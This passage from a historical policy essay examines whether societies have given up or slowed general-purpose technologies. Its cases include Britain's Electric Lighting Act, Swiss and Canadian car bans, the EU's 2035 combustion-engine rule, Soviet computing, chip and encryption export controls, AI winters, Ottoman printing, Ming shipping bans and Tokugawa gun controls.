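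The Chinese government objected above all to foreigners building a railway on its soil without its consent, although writers often attribute the demolition to hostility to machines. Shen Baozhen, the governor-general who had the line removed, had earlier run the Fuzhou shipyard, which built steam warships. The line was only about nine miles long. A Chinese mining company opened a short railway in the north in 1881, and trains returned to the Wusong route in 1898. China built very few railways in between, and conservative officials resisted them, so policy explains some of the country's slow start.

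### Electric lighting in Britain

Fewer cases involve electricity. Kelly's *The Futility of Prohibition* lists it with automobiles, vaccines and computers among inventions "banned on a wide scale", but gives no place or date for the ban, so the remark is not evidence that any country banned electricity. Kelly counted about 40 large prohibitions in a thousand years, including those that a religious group imposed on its members. By that definition, the refusal of some Amish communities to connect their homes to the public grid might qualify, although many of them use batteries or generators and their neighbours are free to use the grid.

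Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 more plausibly slowed the spread of electricity. Companies that wanted to lay cables under the streets needed official permission, and the Act let the local authority buy them out after 21 years. The authority would pay only what the plant was worth on that date, and nothing for the company's customers or future profits. Parliament had seen gas and water companies become private monopolies and wanted to prevent another. Many towns also owned gasworks, which gave them a reason to delay a competitor.

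Investors disliked these terms because a station they would eventually lose had to earn more each year. Suppose a company spends 100 on a power station and its investors want to earn 5% a year. If they can keep the station for ever, and it never wears out, it needs to bring in 5 a year. If they lose it after 21 years for no payment, they must also recover the original 100 by then, so it needs to bring in 7.8 a year. An 1888 amendment to the Act extended the period to 42 years, which reduces the figure to 5.7. The example exaggerates the burden, because a town would have paid something for the plant, but it shows that the amendment removed most of it.

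Investment in power stations picked up after the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 was amended in 1888, which suggests that the Act's original terms had discouraged it. But engineers were also learning to use transformers to send current over longer distances, which could also explain the increase. Two early ventures suggest that competition from gas held electricity back. Godalming, in Surrey, had a public electricity supply from 1881, before the Act, and returned to gas in 1884 because electric lighting cost too much. Edison's company opened a power station at Holborn Viaduct in London in early 1882. It could run cables along the viaduct without digging up the street, but it still lost money and closed in 1886.

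The United States had no equivalent of the 1882 Act, but its factories were still slow to adopt electric power. Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a survey of electrification and computing, calculate that electricity did not supply 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry until 1894, and that its spread levelled off around 1929. The comparison is loose because driving machines differs from lighting streets. The British Act probably discouraged some investors, and cheap gas discouraged others. The Act's original terms lasted only six years, so it could have slowed electrification for longer only if the early setback had lasting effects.

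### The places that banned cars

The Swiss canton of Graubünden was one of two governments that banned cars outright in the early twentieth century. It closed its roads to them in 1900. Its mountain roads were narrow, cars raised dust and scared horses, and people who had invested in railways and coaches did not want the competition. Drivers crossing the canton had to have horses pull their cars. Voters considered the question about ten times before they admitted cars in 1925.

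Prince Edward Island, a Canadian farming province, banned cars from its public roads in 1908 for similar reasons. In 1913 it began allowing them on certain days of the week, which kept the roads clear for market days and churchgoing, and by 1919 it had lifted the remaining restrictions.

Both bans kept cars away, but neither territory made cars or had a market large enough to matter to carmakers. Engineers in Detroit and Paris improved the engine just as fast as before. People in Graubünden could also travel on the Rhaetian Railway, which was extending its lines through the canton during those years. Visitors who arrived by car at the canton's borders kept the ban under debate, and other local bans have faced the same pressure.

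### The EU's 2035 rule

The European Union's rule on new cars applies to a far larger market. The European Commission proposed it in July 2021, and the Parliament approved it in February 2023. EU Reporter's *CO2 emissions* (2023) lists the rule's aims as meeting climate targets, benefiting citizens and stimulating innovation in zero-emission technologies. Manufacturers must cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from 2021 levels by 55% by 2030 and by 100% by 2035. Petrol and diesel cars cannot meet a target of zero, so the rule would end sales of new ones. Mediafax's *Mașinile pe benzină și motorină, salvate după 2035?* notes that people could keep driving the cars they already had.

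The Commission proposed a weaker target in December 2025. Manufacturers would cut emissions by 90% and compensate for the rest, for example by using low-carbon European steel. AFP's *EU Weakens 2035 Combustion-Engine Ban To Boost Car Industry* (2025) describes heavy lobbying by carmakers, who complained of Chinese competition and customers' reluctance to buy electric cars. Battery cars made up just over 16% of new vehicles sold in the first nine months of 2025.

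The Parliament's Environment Committee went further on 4 November 2026, voting 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5%. Manufacturers could cover another 7.5 percentage points with steel credits and would not have to compensate for the last 5. The committee would also treat cars that run only on approved renewable or low-carbon fuels as zero-emission, according to Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30* (2026). France and Germany had meanwhile agreed to support a 90% cut without compensation.

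None of this had become law by early December 2026. On 2 December, Aktiencheck's *Verbrenner-Aus* (2026) expected the full Parliament and the member governments to settle their positions that month and then negotiate with each other. Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026) reports that the 100% target remains in force until they finish. The rule was therefore unlikely to change before the end of the year, although all the main proposals would weaken it.

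If emissions must fall by 87.5% rather than 100%, one new car in eight could still run on petrol or diesel, assuming the remaining emissions all came from ordinary cars at the 2021 average. Hybrids emit less, so manufacturers could sell more of them within the same total. *Решено*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, cites an estimate by the campaign group Transport & Environment that up to 39% of new cars could still have a combustion engine. At that share, each would have to emit, on average, about a third as much as a new car did in 2021. Primary Ignition reports that the group puts the possible share at 50% for electric cars that carry a small engine to extend their range.

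The European Union's original rule would have ended one large use of the internal combustion engine without forgoing the technology altogether. It covered only new cars and vans in 27 countries. Lorries, ships, aircraft and farm machinery would still have burned fuel, and European manufacturers could still have sold petrol cars abroad. Similarly, governments had earlier removed lead from petrol without giving up petrol.

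The rule also relies on a substitute: lawmakers expected Europeans to buy electric cars instead, and set the date twelve years ahead so that manufacturers could prepare. The rule is therefore closer to planned displacement, in which a government sets a date for the old technology to leave the market and helps a replacement arrive by then.

Planned displacement differs from the ordinary kind, in which electric motors replaced steam engines in American factories because factory owners preferred them. The EU's 2035 deadline would affect only buyers who would still choose petrol cars that year. If there were hardly any, the rule would change little, because the market would already have made the switch. It would be real restraint if half of all buyers still wanted petrol, since the EU would be making them accept a worse or more expensive car for the sake of the climate.

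European governments adopted the rule when they expected electric cars to improve quickly. They began to weaken it in 2025, when sales disappointed them and European manufacturers fell behind Chinese ones. Spain and several other countries objected, so the retreat was not inevitable. But the episode fits the economic argument about substitutes, and it gives little reason to think that Europe would have agreed to stop selling petrol cars with nothing to replace them.

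### How the cases compare

The technology was available in every case, because somebody was already using it or could buy it elsewhere. The table shows whether each case meets the other parts of the test.

| Restriction | Who decided | Reach | Duration | What people could use instead | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's patent | Parliament and the patent holders | Separate condensers in Britain | 1769–1800 | Newcomen engines, or Watt's under licence | Monopoly; any slowing disputed |
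| Tolls on steam carriages | Parliament and road trusts | Some British roads | From 1831, easing within a few years | Horses, then railways | Brief local restriction |
| Locomotive Acts | Parliament | Powered vehicles on British roads | 1861–1896, strictest from 1865 | Horses and railways | Local; nearest to durable slowing |
| London–Birmingham railway | House of Lords | One line | 1832–1833 | Coaches and canals | Brief delay |
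| Austrian resistance to steam railways | Francis I | Austrian Empire | Until 1835 | Horse railways | Local delay of a few years |
| Russian resistance to railways | Finance minister, whom the tsar overruled | Russian Empire | Until 1842 | Rivers and roads | Local delay; size uncertain |
| Wusong railway | Qing officials | One line | 1877–1898 | Roads and steamships | Local removal |
| Electric Lighting Act | Parliament | Britain | 1882–1888 | Gas | Possible short slowing |
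| Graubünden car ban | Canton and its voters | One canton | 1900–1925 | Horses and railways | Local ban of 25 years |
| Prince Edward Island car ban | Province | One province | 1908–1919, partial from 1913 | Horses and railways | Local ban |
| EU 2035 rule | EU institutions | New cars and vans in 27 countries | Due in 2035; under revision | Electric cars | Planned displacement |

None of these restrictions amounts to giving up a general-purpose technology, because none applied worldwide or covered all the uses of steam, electricity or the internal combustion engine. The Locomotive Acts came closest to slowing one for a long time. They lasted more than 25 years in Britain, then the leading industrial country, and their speed limits made fast passenger vehicles pointless. But they affected only road vehicles, while steam engines spread through British factories, railways and ships.

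Graubünden's car ban just reaches the 25-year threshold. Its effect was clearer, because hardly anyone could drive there, but it covered only one canton. Watt's patent lasted 31 years and affected a more central part of the technology. It would be the most important of the three cases if it had held back steam engines for its full term, but even Boldrin and Levine don't claim a delay that long.

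## Was computing ever given up or slowed?

Several governments have restricted computing. Soviet propagandists attacked the ideas behind it, North Korea keeps nearly all its people off the internet, and the United States limits what its rivals can buy. All three governments kept using computers themselves, so the main question is how much the restrictions slowed anyone down.

### The Soviet campaign against cybernetics

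The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet officials ordered more anti-American propaganda in 1949, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, and cybernetics was an easy target. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that in May 1950 a newspaper's science editor mocked Americans' fascination with "thinking machines", apparently after seeing a computer on the cover of Time magazine. Other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities. They called cybernetics a pseudo-science, mostly without reading Wiener, whose book had disappeared from Soviet libraries.

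The Soviet state was secretly building computers even as some critics raised what sounds like a concern about risk, claiming that capitalists wanted robots to replace workers and soldiers. In January 1950 it set two teams competing to build a large computer for military calculations. Seven copies of the winning machine, the Strela, went into service, and engineers used it to help design the hydrogen bomb. Computer specialists protected themselves by avoiding suspect words, writing "storage" instead of "memory".

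The Soviet campaign against cybernetics narrowed what computers were used for. Gerovitch (2001) argues in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* that specialists protected computing by keeping it separate from cybernetics, which limited computers to mathematical physics and ruled out modelling in biology and the social sciences. Nuclear weapons and missile programmes left little computing capacity for civilian work in any case.

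But the campaign did not cause the Soviet lag. In September 1950, four months after the first attack, the director of a leading computing institute told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. They were behind, but he exaggerated the gap, since the first American electronic computer was only about five years old.

Official hostility lasted about five years. Stalin died in 1953, and in August 1955 a philosophy journal that had attacked cybernetics published a defence of it by three military computing specialists. Glushkov recalls in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that the Academy of Sciences opened a computing centre in 1953 and that a 1955 decree ordered more in the Soviet republics. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

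The Soviet Union still had far fewer computers than the West, despite official enthusiasm for them. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a count from January 1970 that found 5,500 computers operating in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. Soviet factories built only about 350 of the BESM-6, one of the country's most advanced machines, in 20 years. The shortage is better evidence of weak manufacturing than of a decision to hold computing back.

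### The national network that the Politburo declined to fund

Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes how repeated attempts to build a nationwide Soviet computer network failed between 1959 and 1989. Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel, proposed an early version that would have served the military in wartime and been used to plan the economy in peacetime, when the military needed less computing. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, says the military refused because it did not want civilian work on its machines.

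The best-known plan was OGAS, the All-State Automated System, which the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov took to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. He wanted to link computer centres across the country so that planners could model the whole economy and make decisions faster. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* says he hoped the network might also lead to electronic currency. The United States had started ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier. According to New East Digital Archive, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised to back Glushkov. But the Politburo declined to fund the full network and supported smaller, local systems instead.

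Rivalry within the government seems to have been the main obstacle. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how officials at every level resisted computerised planning because it threatened their power, and stalled it with reviews and reorganisations. By most accounts the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition in 1970 because he did not want a rival agency to control the network. The plan would also have been very expensive. Officials feared for their budgets and authority, but there is little sign that they thought the network would endanger anyone else.

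It is less clear that the Soviet Union could have built the network if it had chosen to. A review in Furtherfield notes that the Soviet military already had a network in the 1960s. Gerovitch (2008) looks for a political explanation, since Soviet engineers had overcome harder technical problems in other programmes. Civilian planners, however, had very few computers; Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Moscow institute responsible for developing computerised planning got its first machine in 1967 and had to install it in a high school. Its first "network" consisted of two computers. The Politburo could probably have paid for a useful network by the end of the 1970s, but perhaps not for one that could run the economy.

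The Soviet Union abandoned only Glushkov's full design for OGAS, although Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists OGAS itself among technologies that governments abandoned. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) still describes OGAS as the most important Soviet effort of the previous decade to improve economic management by technical means. In practice, each ministry built its own incompatible system, and the Soviet Union ended up with many computers that could not share information and even more paperwork than before.

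The plan worried American officials more than it appealed to Soviet leaders. Although it was never built, it made some Americans want to move faster. In October 1962 President Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger warned that if the United States kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Kennedy's science adviser thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was ridiculous, but he set up an expert panel at the president's request.

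### States that keep citizens off the internet

Bekar and colleagues count the internet as a general-purpose technology in its own right, and North Korea has gone furthest in restricting it. Most people there with a computer or smartphone can reach only a domestic network of approved sites, and only a small number of officials, researchers and foreigners can use the internet. The state still uses computers in factories, laboratories and weapons programmes. It also trains hackers, whom the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

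Cuba restricted access less completely and then opened up. It did not let the public buy computers freely until 2008, and most people who could get online before 2013 had access only to email or a domestic network. The government opened public internet rooms in 2013, added Wi-Fi hotspots in 2015 and allowed mobile internet in 2018. Cuban policy was not the only cause of the limited access, because the American embargo had also made connections slow and expensive. Throughout this period Cuba used computers in medicine and biotechnology and trained programmers at a dedicated university. People without a connection shared films and software on hard drives.

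Turkmenistan kept almost everyone offline until President Saparmurat Niyazov died in 2006. His successors let people connect, but through a slow state-controlled service that blocks much of the foreign internet. The government also offers banking and public services online.

North Korea has banned public use of the internet for more than 25 years. Its leaders think the internet is dangerous because it would let people read and say things the government cannot control, so they reserve it for people they trust. To forgo the internet, a government would have to give up its own access too.

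### Export controls

Export controls keep a technology from rivals while the country imposing them continues to use and improve it. Governments impose these controls because they think the technology is valuable, so even a successful control does not show that a country gave the technology up.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950 to 1994, its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers above a certain performance level. They raised the limits as ordinary computers improved. Any member could block an exception, but governments could not always stop their own companies from breaking the rules. In the early 1980s, for example, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet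 Union computer-controlled milling equipment that American officials said would make its submarines quieter.

CoCom lasted 44 years, so if it held Soviet computing back, it counts as a durable slowing. It probably did to some extent, but its effect is hard to separate from those of poor factories and feuding ministries. From the early 1970s the Soviet bloc mass-produced computers modelled on IBM's System/360. Copying got around some of the controls, but it left Soviet engineers following designs that were several years old.

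The United States now applies similar controls to China. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and the US government tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023.

The United States then both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it let sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, with conditions on testing and quantity, while still barring sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By then it had revised the controls every year since 2022. China's government has also discouraged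 Chinese companies from buying some of the permitted chips, because it wants them to use domestic ones.

The American government wants its own companies to keep the best chips and use them to build more capable AI. By contrast, a general limit on the computation used to train AI models would also bind the country that imposed it.

### The encryption dispute

In the early 1990s, American law classed encryption software as a munition. Americans could use strong encryption within the country, but companies needed a licence to export it, and the government usually approved only weak versions. Mass-market software sold abroad typically used 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible keys of that length, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all.

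The restriction failed in stages:

1. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years over the export and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.
2. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government. Two agencies would each hold half of the key and release it for an authorised wiretap.
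3. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the wiretap feature. The chip checked a 16-bit code to make sure that the information needed for a wiretap was present, and a computer could forge a valid code after about 65,000 guesses on average. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones.
4. In late 1996 the administration took commercial encryption off the munitions list. It allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover them. A federal judge had held that April that source code was speech, and in December she ruled that the licensing scheme for exporting encryption software was unconstitutional.
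5. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a review.

The Clipper Chip was formally voluntary, although Barnett and colleagues describe it as a mandatory backdoor. They also say that the government prosecuted developers, but Zimmermann was never charged. Their figure of five years is a little short, because the main export limits lasted nearly seven years after Clipper was announced. Their explanation, that encryption software spread globally through the internet, is sound but incomplete.

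By the late 1990s, American export restrictions no longer kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, because copying software costs almost nothing and programmers abroad could write their own. Faster computers had also made the weak keys that could be exported useless. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that speed a 56-bit key would have taken 26 years, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine that found one in under three days. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

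Advanced chips are easier to control than encryption because only a few companies can make them, using equipment from a few suppliers, and smugglers have to move physical goods. The failure of the encryption rules is therefore weak evidence of how long the chip controls will hold.

### Did anything slow the world frontier?

American companies and laboratories led computing for most of this history, and none of these restrictions stopped them from building faster machines. The Soviet Union might have contributed more to world computing with different policies, but nobody can measure how much more. The internet bans in North Korea, Cuba and Turkmenistan affected countries that had little influence on the technology's progress.

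The encryption rules had the clearest worldwide effect. American companies dominated the software market, so millions of people abroad used browsers with weak keys for several years. This slowed the spread of strong encryption, although researchers went on developing it and Americans could already use it. The chip controls may eventually affect the most advanced AI as well, because Chinese companies are among its leading developers. It is unclear whether the controls would slow or speed up its development, since they make computation scarcer in China but also give the Chinese government a reason to spend more on its own chips.

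### AI winters

Work at the frontier of AI has slowed before, but for a different reason. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, attribute the "AI winters" of the late 1970s and the 1990s to high expectations, limited computing power and the withdrawal of funding. They identified US AI patents by four methods, and all four showed a slowdown from 1990 to the early 2000s.

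The funding cuts were deliberate, but they came from disappointment with AI rather than fear of it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and support for it shrank. In the early 1990s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas counts this as a case of restraint, but notes that the agency moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

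The AI winters fit the argument that a large buyer can slow a young technology just by declining to pay for it. But they are weak evidence that anyone would turn down a technology that worked, since companies began spending heavily on AI again after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

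## What happened where societies restricted or gave up printing, ocean-going ships, firearms or the wheel?

Some societies went without an important technology for far longer than any government has restricted computing. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493, yet Ottoman Muslims printed almost nothing for more than two centuries. Ming China stopped sending great fleets across the Indian Ocean. Japan, according to a popular book, gave up guns for over 200 years. Carts disappeared from much of the Middle East for even longer. Bekar and colleagues include printing, the three-masted sailing ship and the wheel in their long list of general-purpose technologies, but not firearms. Historians' accounts of most of these cases now differ from the popular versions.

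### Did Ottoman sultans ban printing?

Nobody has found the two decrees said to have banned printing in Arabic characters, the script of Ottoman Turkish. Sultan Bayezid II supposedly issued the first in 1485, and his son Selim I supposedly renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. According to Coşgel and colleagues, a 1911 article mentioned one of the decrees. Five years later, another scholar objected that the writer could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no decrees from before 1553. Most later books repeated the story anyway.

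Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the supposed Ottoman ban on printing as a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it the standard account. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes her conclusion that the available sources do not support a ban. She thinks the story grew out of European attempts to explain why Ottomans did not print, and that historians who still ask why they did not are assuming that print transforms any society that adopts it.

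Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but still think that printing was severely restricted. When Sultan Ahmed III authorised a Turkish press in 1727, he promised in his decree that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which suggests that he was lifting a restriction. They also point out that before the eighteenth century, all the empire's printed books in Arabic script came from abroad. That is good evidence that Ottomans were not printing in the script, but not that anyone had forbidden it. Christians in Aleppo printed an Arabic New Testament in 1706, 21 years before the sultan's decree, so any ban was either incomplete or poorly enforced.

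Printing was available in the Ottoman Empire. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal printed the Torah and secular books in Hebrew characters, and Armenians had a press by the 1560s. Coşgel and colleagues say the government allowed these presses on condition that they avoided Arabic characters. Printers in Italy and France had meanwhile printed Arabic, and in 1588 the sultan let two Italian merchants import books.

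### What the first Turkish press achieved

İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam who worked for the Ottoman government, ran the press that Ahmed III authorised. The empire's chief religious authority approved the press in a legal opinion that did not cover books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet or the interpretation of the Qur'an. Başaran (2023) reports in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* that the same opinion appointed three religious scholars to check the books for mistakes and a fourth to oversee the proofreading.

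Müteferrika published his first book in 1729 and produced only 17 titles. After he died in 1747, the press worked intermittently until the government founded an Imperial Press in 1797 to supply textbooks. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes Müteferrika's venture as an accident in a society that was not ready for it, and dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

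The slow growth of Ottoman printing after 1727 fits a weak market, a remaining restriction, or both. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread soon after that date, so the delay suggests weak demand. Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at only 2 to 3% even around 1800. But Müteferrika could not print most religious books, which were probably the ones people wanted most, and Coşgel and colleagues observe that Europeans bought huge numbers of Bibles when few of them could read. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* also lists opposition from scribes and the difficulty of printing Arabic among the explanations historians have offered.

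### Why a sultan might have wanted a ban

Coşgel and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Religious scholars taught largely by word of mouth and told their listeners that the sultan had a right to rule, which made people more willing to pay taxes. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, so the scholars' support would have been worth less to the sultan.

Suppose the economy produces 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it. If free printing raised output to 110 but cut his share to 17%, his revenue would fall from 20 to 18.7, even though his subjects would be richer.

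The formal model lets the ruler choose how much use of the technology to allow, written θ. It runs from 1, meaning none, to θ*, the amount that would benefit society most. Output rises in proportion to θ, while the ruler's share varies with e^(γθ), so his revenue is proportional to θ × e^(γθ). The number γ is positive if the technology strengthens his authority and negative if it weakens it. When γ is negative, his revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, which gives three outcomes:

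- If the peak is at or above θ*, he allows the technology freely.
- If it falls between 1 and θ*, he allows some uses and forbids others. With γ = −0.8 and θ* = 2, for example, he stops at 1.25.
- If it is at or below 1, he suppresses the technology altogether.

The ruler must also pay to enforce a restriction. Inspectors can recognise a forbidden script more easily than a forbidden argument, which would explain why the Ottomans let minorities print in their own alphabets. The model also explains why sultans adopted guns quickly, since guns strengthened the army that kept them in power. By the eighteenth century the sultan had less to lose from printing, because religious scholars had lost influence and local notables were helping to collect taxes and keep order.

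In the model, sultans have a motive to ban printing, but that is weak evidence that they did. Başaran also doubts the claim in older histories that religious scholars and calligraphers opposed printing. Two chief judges helped to revive the press after Müteferrika's death, and calligraphers later worked on its lettering. But most of her evidence comes from after 1727, so it cannot settle what earlier scholars and calligraphers wanted in 1500.

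If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the spread of printing, a general-purpose technology, was slowed in the Ottoman Empire from 1493 to 1727. Schwartz argues instead that Ottoman Muslims mostly kept using manuscripts because manuscripts served them well enough.

### What European rulers controlled

European rulers censored printers but usually wanted the presses to keep working. Coşgel and colleagues say the scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press there by 20 years. The Catholic Church mainly censored Protestant and other "heretical" works and had no general objection to printing.

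France came closest to a general ban on printing. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass, one of them reportedly at the door of the king's bedroom, Francis I ordered an end to all printing on pain of death. The Parlement of Paris, the high court that registered royal decrees, objected, and he suspended the order within weeks.

England restricted presses for longer. In 1557 the Crown gave control of most printing to the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. In return for their monopoly, the guild's members searched for illegal presses. A decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge. Parliament let the last licensing law lapse in 1695. These rules probably made books scarcer and more expensive, but the government itself printed proclamations and Bibles.

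### The Ming voyages and the ban on private trade

The end of Ming China's state voyages and its ban on private overseas trade were separate policies, though popular accounts often combine them. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 people. He mostly followed routes that merchants already knew, and his main purpose was to impress foreign rulers and bring them into China's tribute system.

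The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, died in 1424. His successor stopped them, and the next emperor allowed only one more. The voyages were extremely expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern border, and many officials resented the court eunuchs who ran the fleets. The government deliberately stopped paying for an enormous programme, but it did not condemn large ships as too dangerous to build. China still had warships and coastal shipping. The Grand Canal, which the Ming had recently restored, carried grain to Beijing, replacing one important use of seagoing ships.

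The ban on private trade began in 1371, 34 years before Zheng He first sailed, so the dynasty built its largest ships while the ban was already in force. The first Ming emperor wanted to cut off pirates and rivals along the coast and to make foreigners trade through official tribute missions. Popular histories cite a later order, from around 1500, that made building seagoing ships with more than two masts punishable by death, and another from 1525 for officials to destroy such ships, which suggests that not everyone had obeyed the first.

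Private shipbuilders and merchants carried on illegally, especially in Fujian and other southern provinces with little good farmland. Smugglers met Japanese and Portuguese traders at Shuangyu, an island harbour near Ningbo, until Ming forces destroyed it in 1548. Stricter enforcement pushed some merchants into piracy. In the 1550s large bands raided the coast. Officials called them Japanese, but many of their members and leaders were Chinese.

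The court gave way in 1567 and licensed merchants to sail from the port of Yuegang in Fujian, though not to Japan. It licensed about 50 ships a year at first and more than 100 by the 1590s. Many carried silk and porcelain to Manila and came back with American silver.

Kelly says in *The Futility of Prohibition* that Ming China outlawed "exploration sailing ships" for three centuries. That cannot be right, because the Ming dynasty itself lasted only 276 years. The possible starting and ending dates give these figures:

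| Period | Years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1371–1567 | 196 | General ban on private overseas trade |
| 1433–1567 | 134 | End of the last state voyage to the licensing of private trade |
| 1433–1644 | 211 | End of the last state voyage to the fall of the dynasty |
| 1371–1684 | 313 | First Ming ban to the end of a later Qing ban |

Only the last period reaches three centuries, and it includes almost 90 years of legal trade. The Qing dynasty imposed its own ban in 1656 to starve out a rival regime on the coast and on Taiwan. It lifted the ban in 1684, after conquering the island.

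Under the Ming policies, Chinese yards stopped building their largest ships, although many naval historians doubt the length of over 120 metres recorded for them in Chinese texts. The ban also made trade riskier for nearly two centuries, which could have discouraged merchants from investing in better ships. But China kept the ability to build and sail ocean-going ships. In 1633 a fleet under Zheng Zhilong, a former pirate, defeated a Dutch squadron off Fujian.

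### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then abandoned them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his argument, they turned away from guns after 1637, for over 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) accepted his account of events but not this conclusion, because Japan was then a closed feudal country enjoying a long peace.

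Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on their work to show that guns remained common, especially among villagers. The main evidence for disarmament is the "sword hunt" of 1588, in which the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons. The order's first article lists firearms, but its second mentions only swords. Officials applied the order mainly to swords because carrying them marked a man as a warrior, and they let villagers keep guns for hunting and for protecting crops from deer and boar.

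Domain records contain the following counts:

- In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641.
- In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.
- In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, almost one for every two households.

Records from around 1637 are especially hard to reconcile with Perrin's account. That year thousands of villagers in Kyushu rose against their lords, and both sides used guns. One lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory, but in 1639 his successor, appointed by the central government, gave them back. Japanese gun production also peaked after the supposed abandonment. Smiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653, but at most about 500 a year by around 1700.

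The Tokugawa shogunate, which governed Japan from 1603 to 1867, restricted how firearms were made, owned and used. From 1607 it supervised the main gunsmiths, who needed its approval for orders. The smiths of one leading centre could not take private commissions again until 1731, and those of Sakai could not until 1746. An order of 1610 forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Lords later had to register guns and license their users. Villagers decided which of their neighbours could be trusted with a gun, and in one case they gave a man's gun to somebody else because they thought him selfish.

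These controls restrained violence more than ownership. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns fired them as signals. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, similarly finds that villagers treated guns as farm tools for most of the period and began to see them as weapons again only in the 1840s.

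Japan's shogunate never banned owning guns, though Kelly says that Japan outlawed them for a century and Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, gives a 250-year ban. The strictest controls on the main gunsmiths lasted roughly a century. The shogunate itself lasted close to 250 years, and some form of gun control was nearly always in force during that time.

Japanese guns also improved very little. Flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, but hardly anyone adopted them. The controls on gunsmiths probably contributed, but so did two centuries without a major war, which gave lords little reason to pay for better guns. The peace ended gradually: armed gangs troubled the countryside from the early nineteenth century, and after American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the domains rushed to buy modern weapons.

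Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the American-led occupation after the Second World War, which disarmed civilians as well as soldiers. By March 1946 the authorities had collected 384,212 hunting rifles, and an ordinance that June banned most private gun ownership. These measures restricted guns far more effectively than anything the shogunate attempted. But the ban is local, applies to a special-purpose technology, and still lets licensed hunters own guns.

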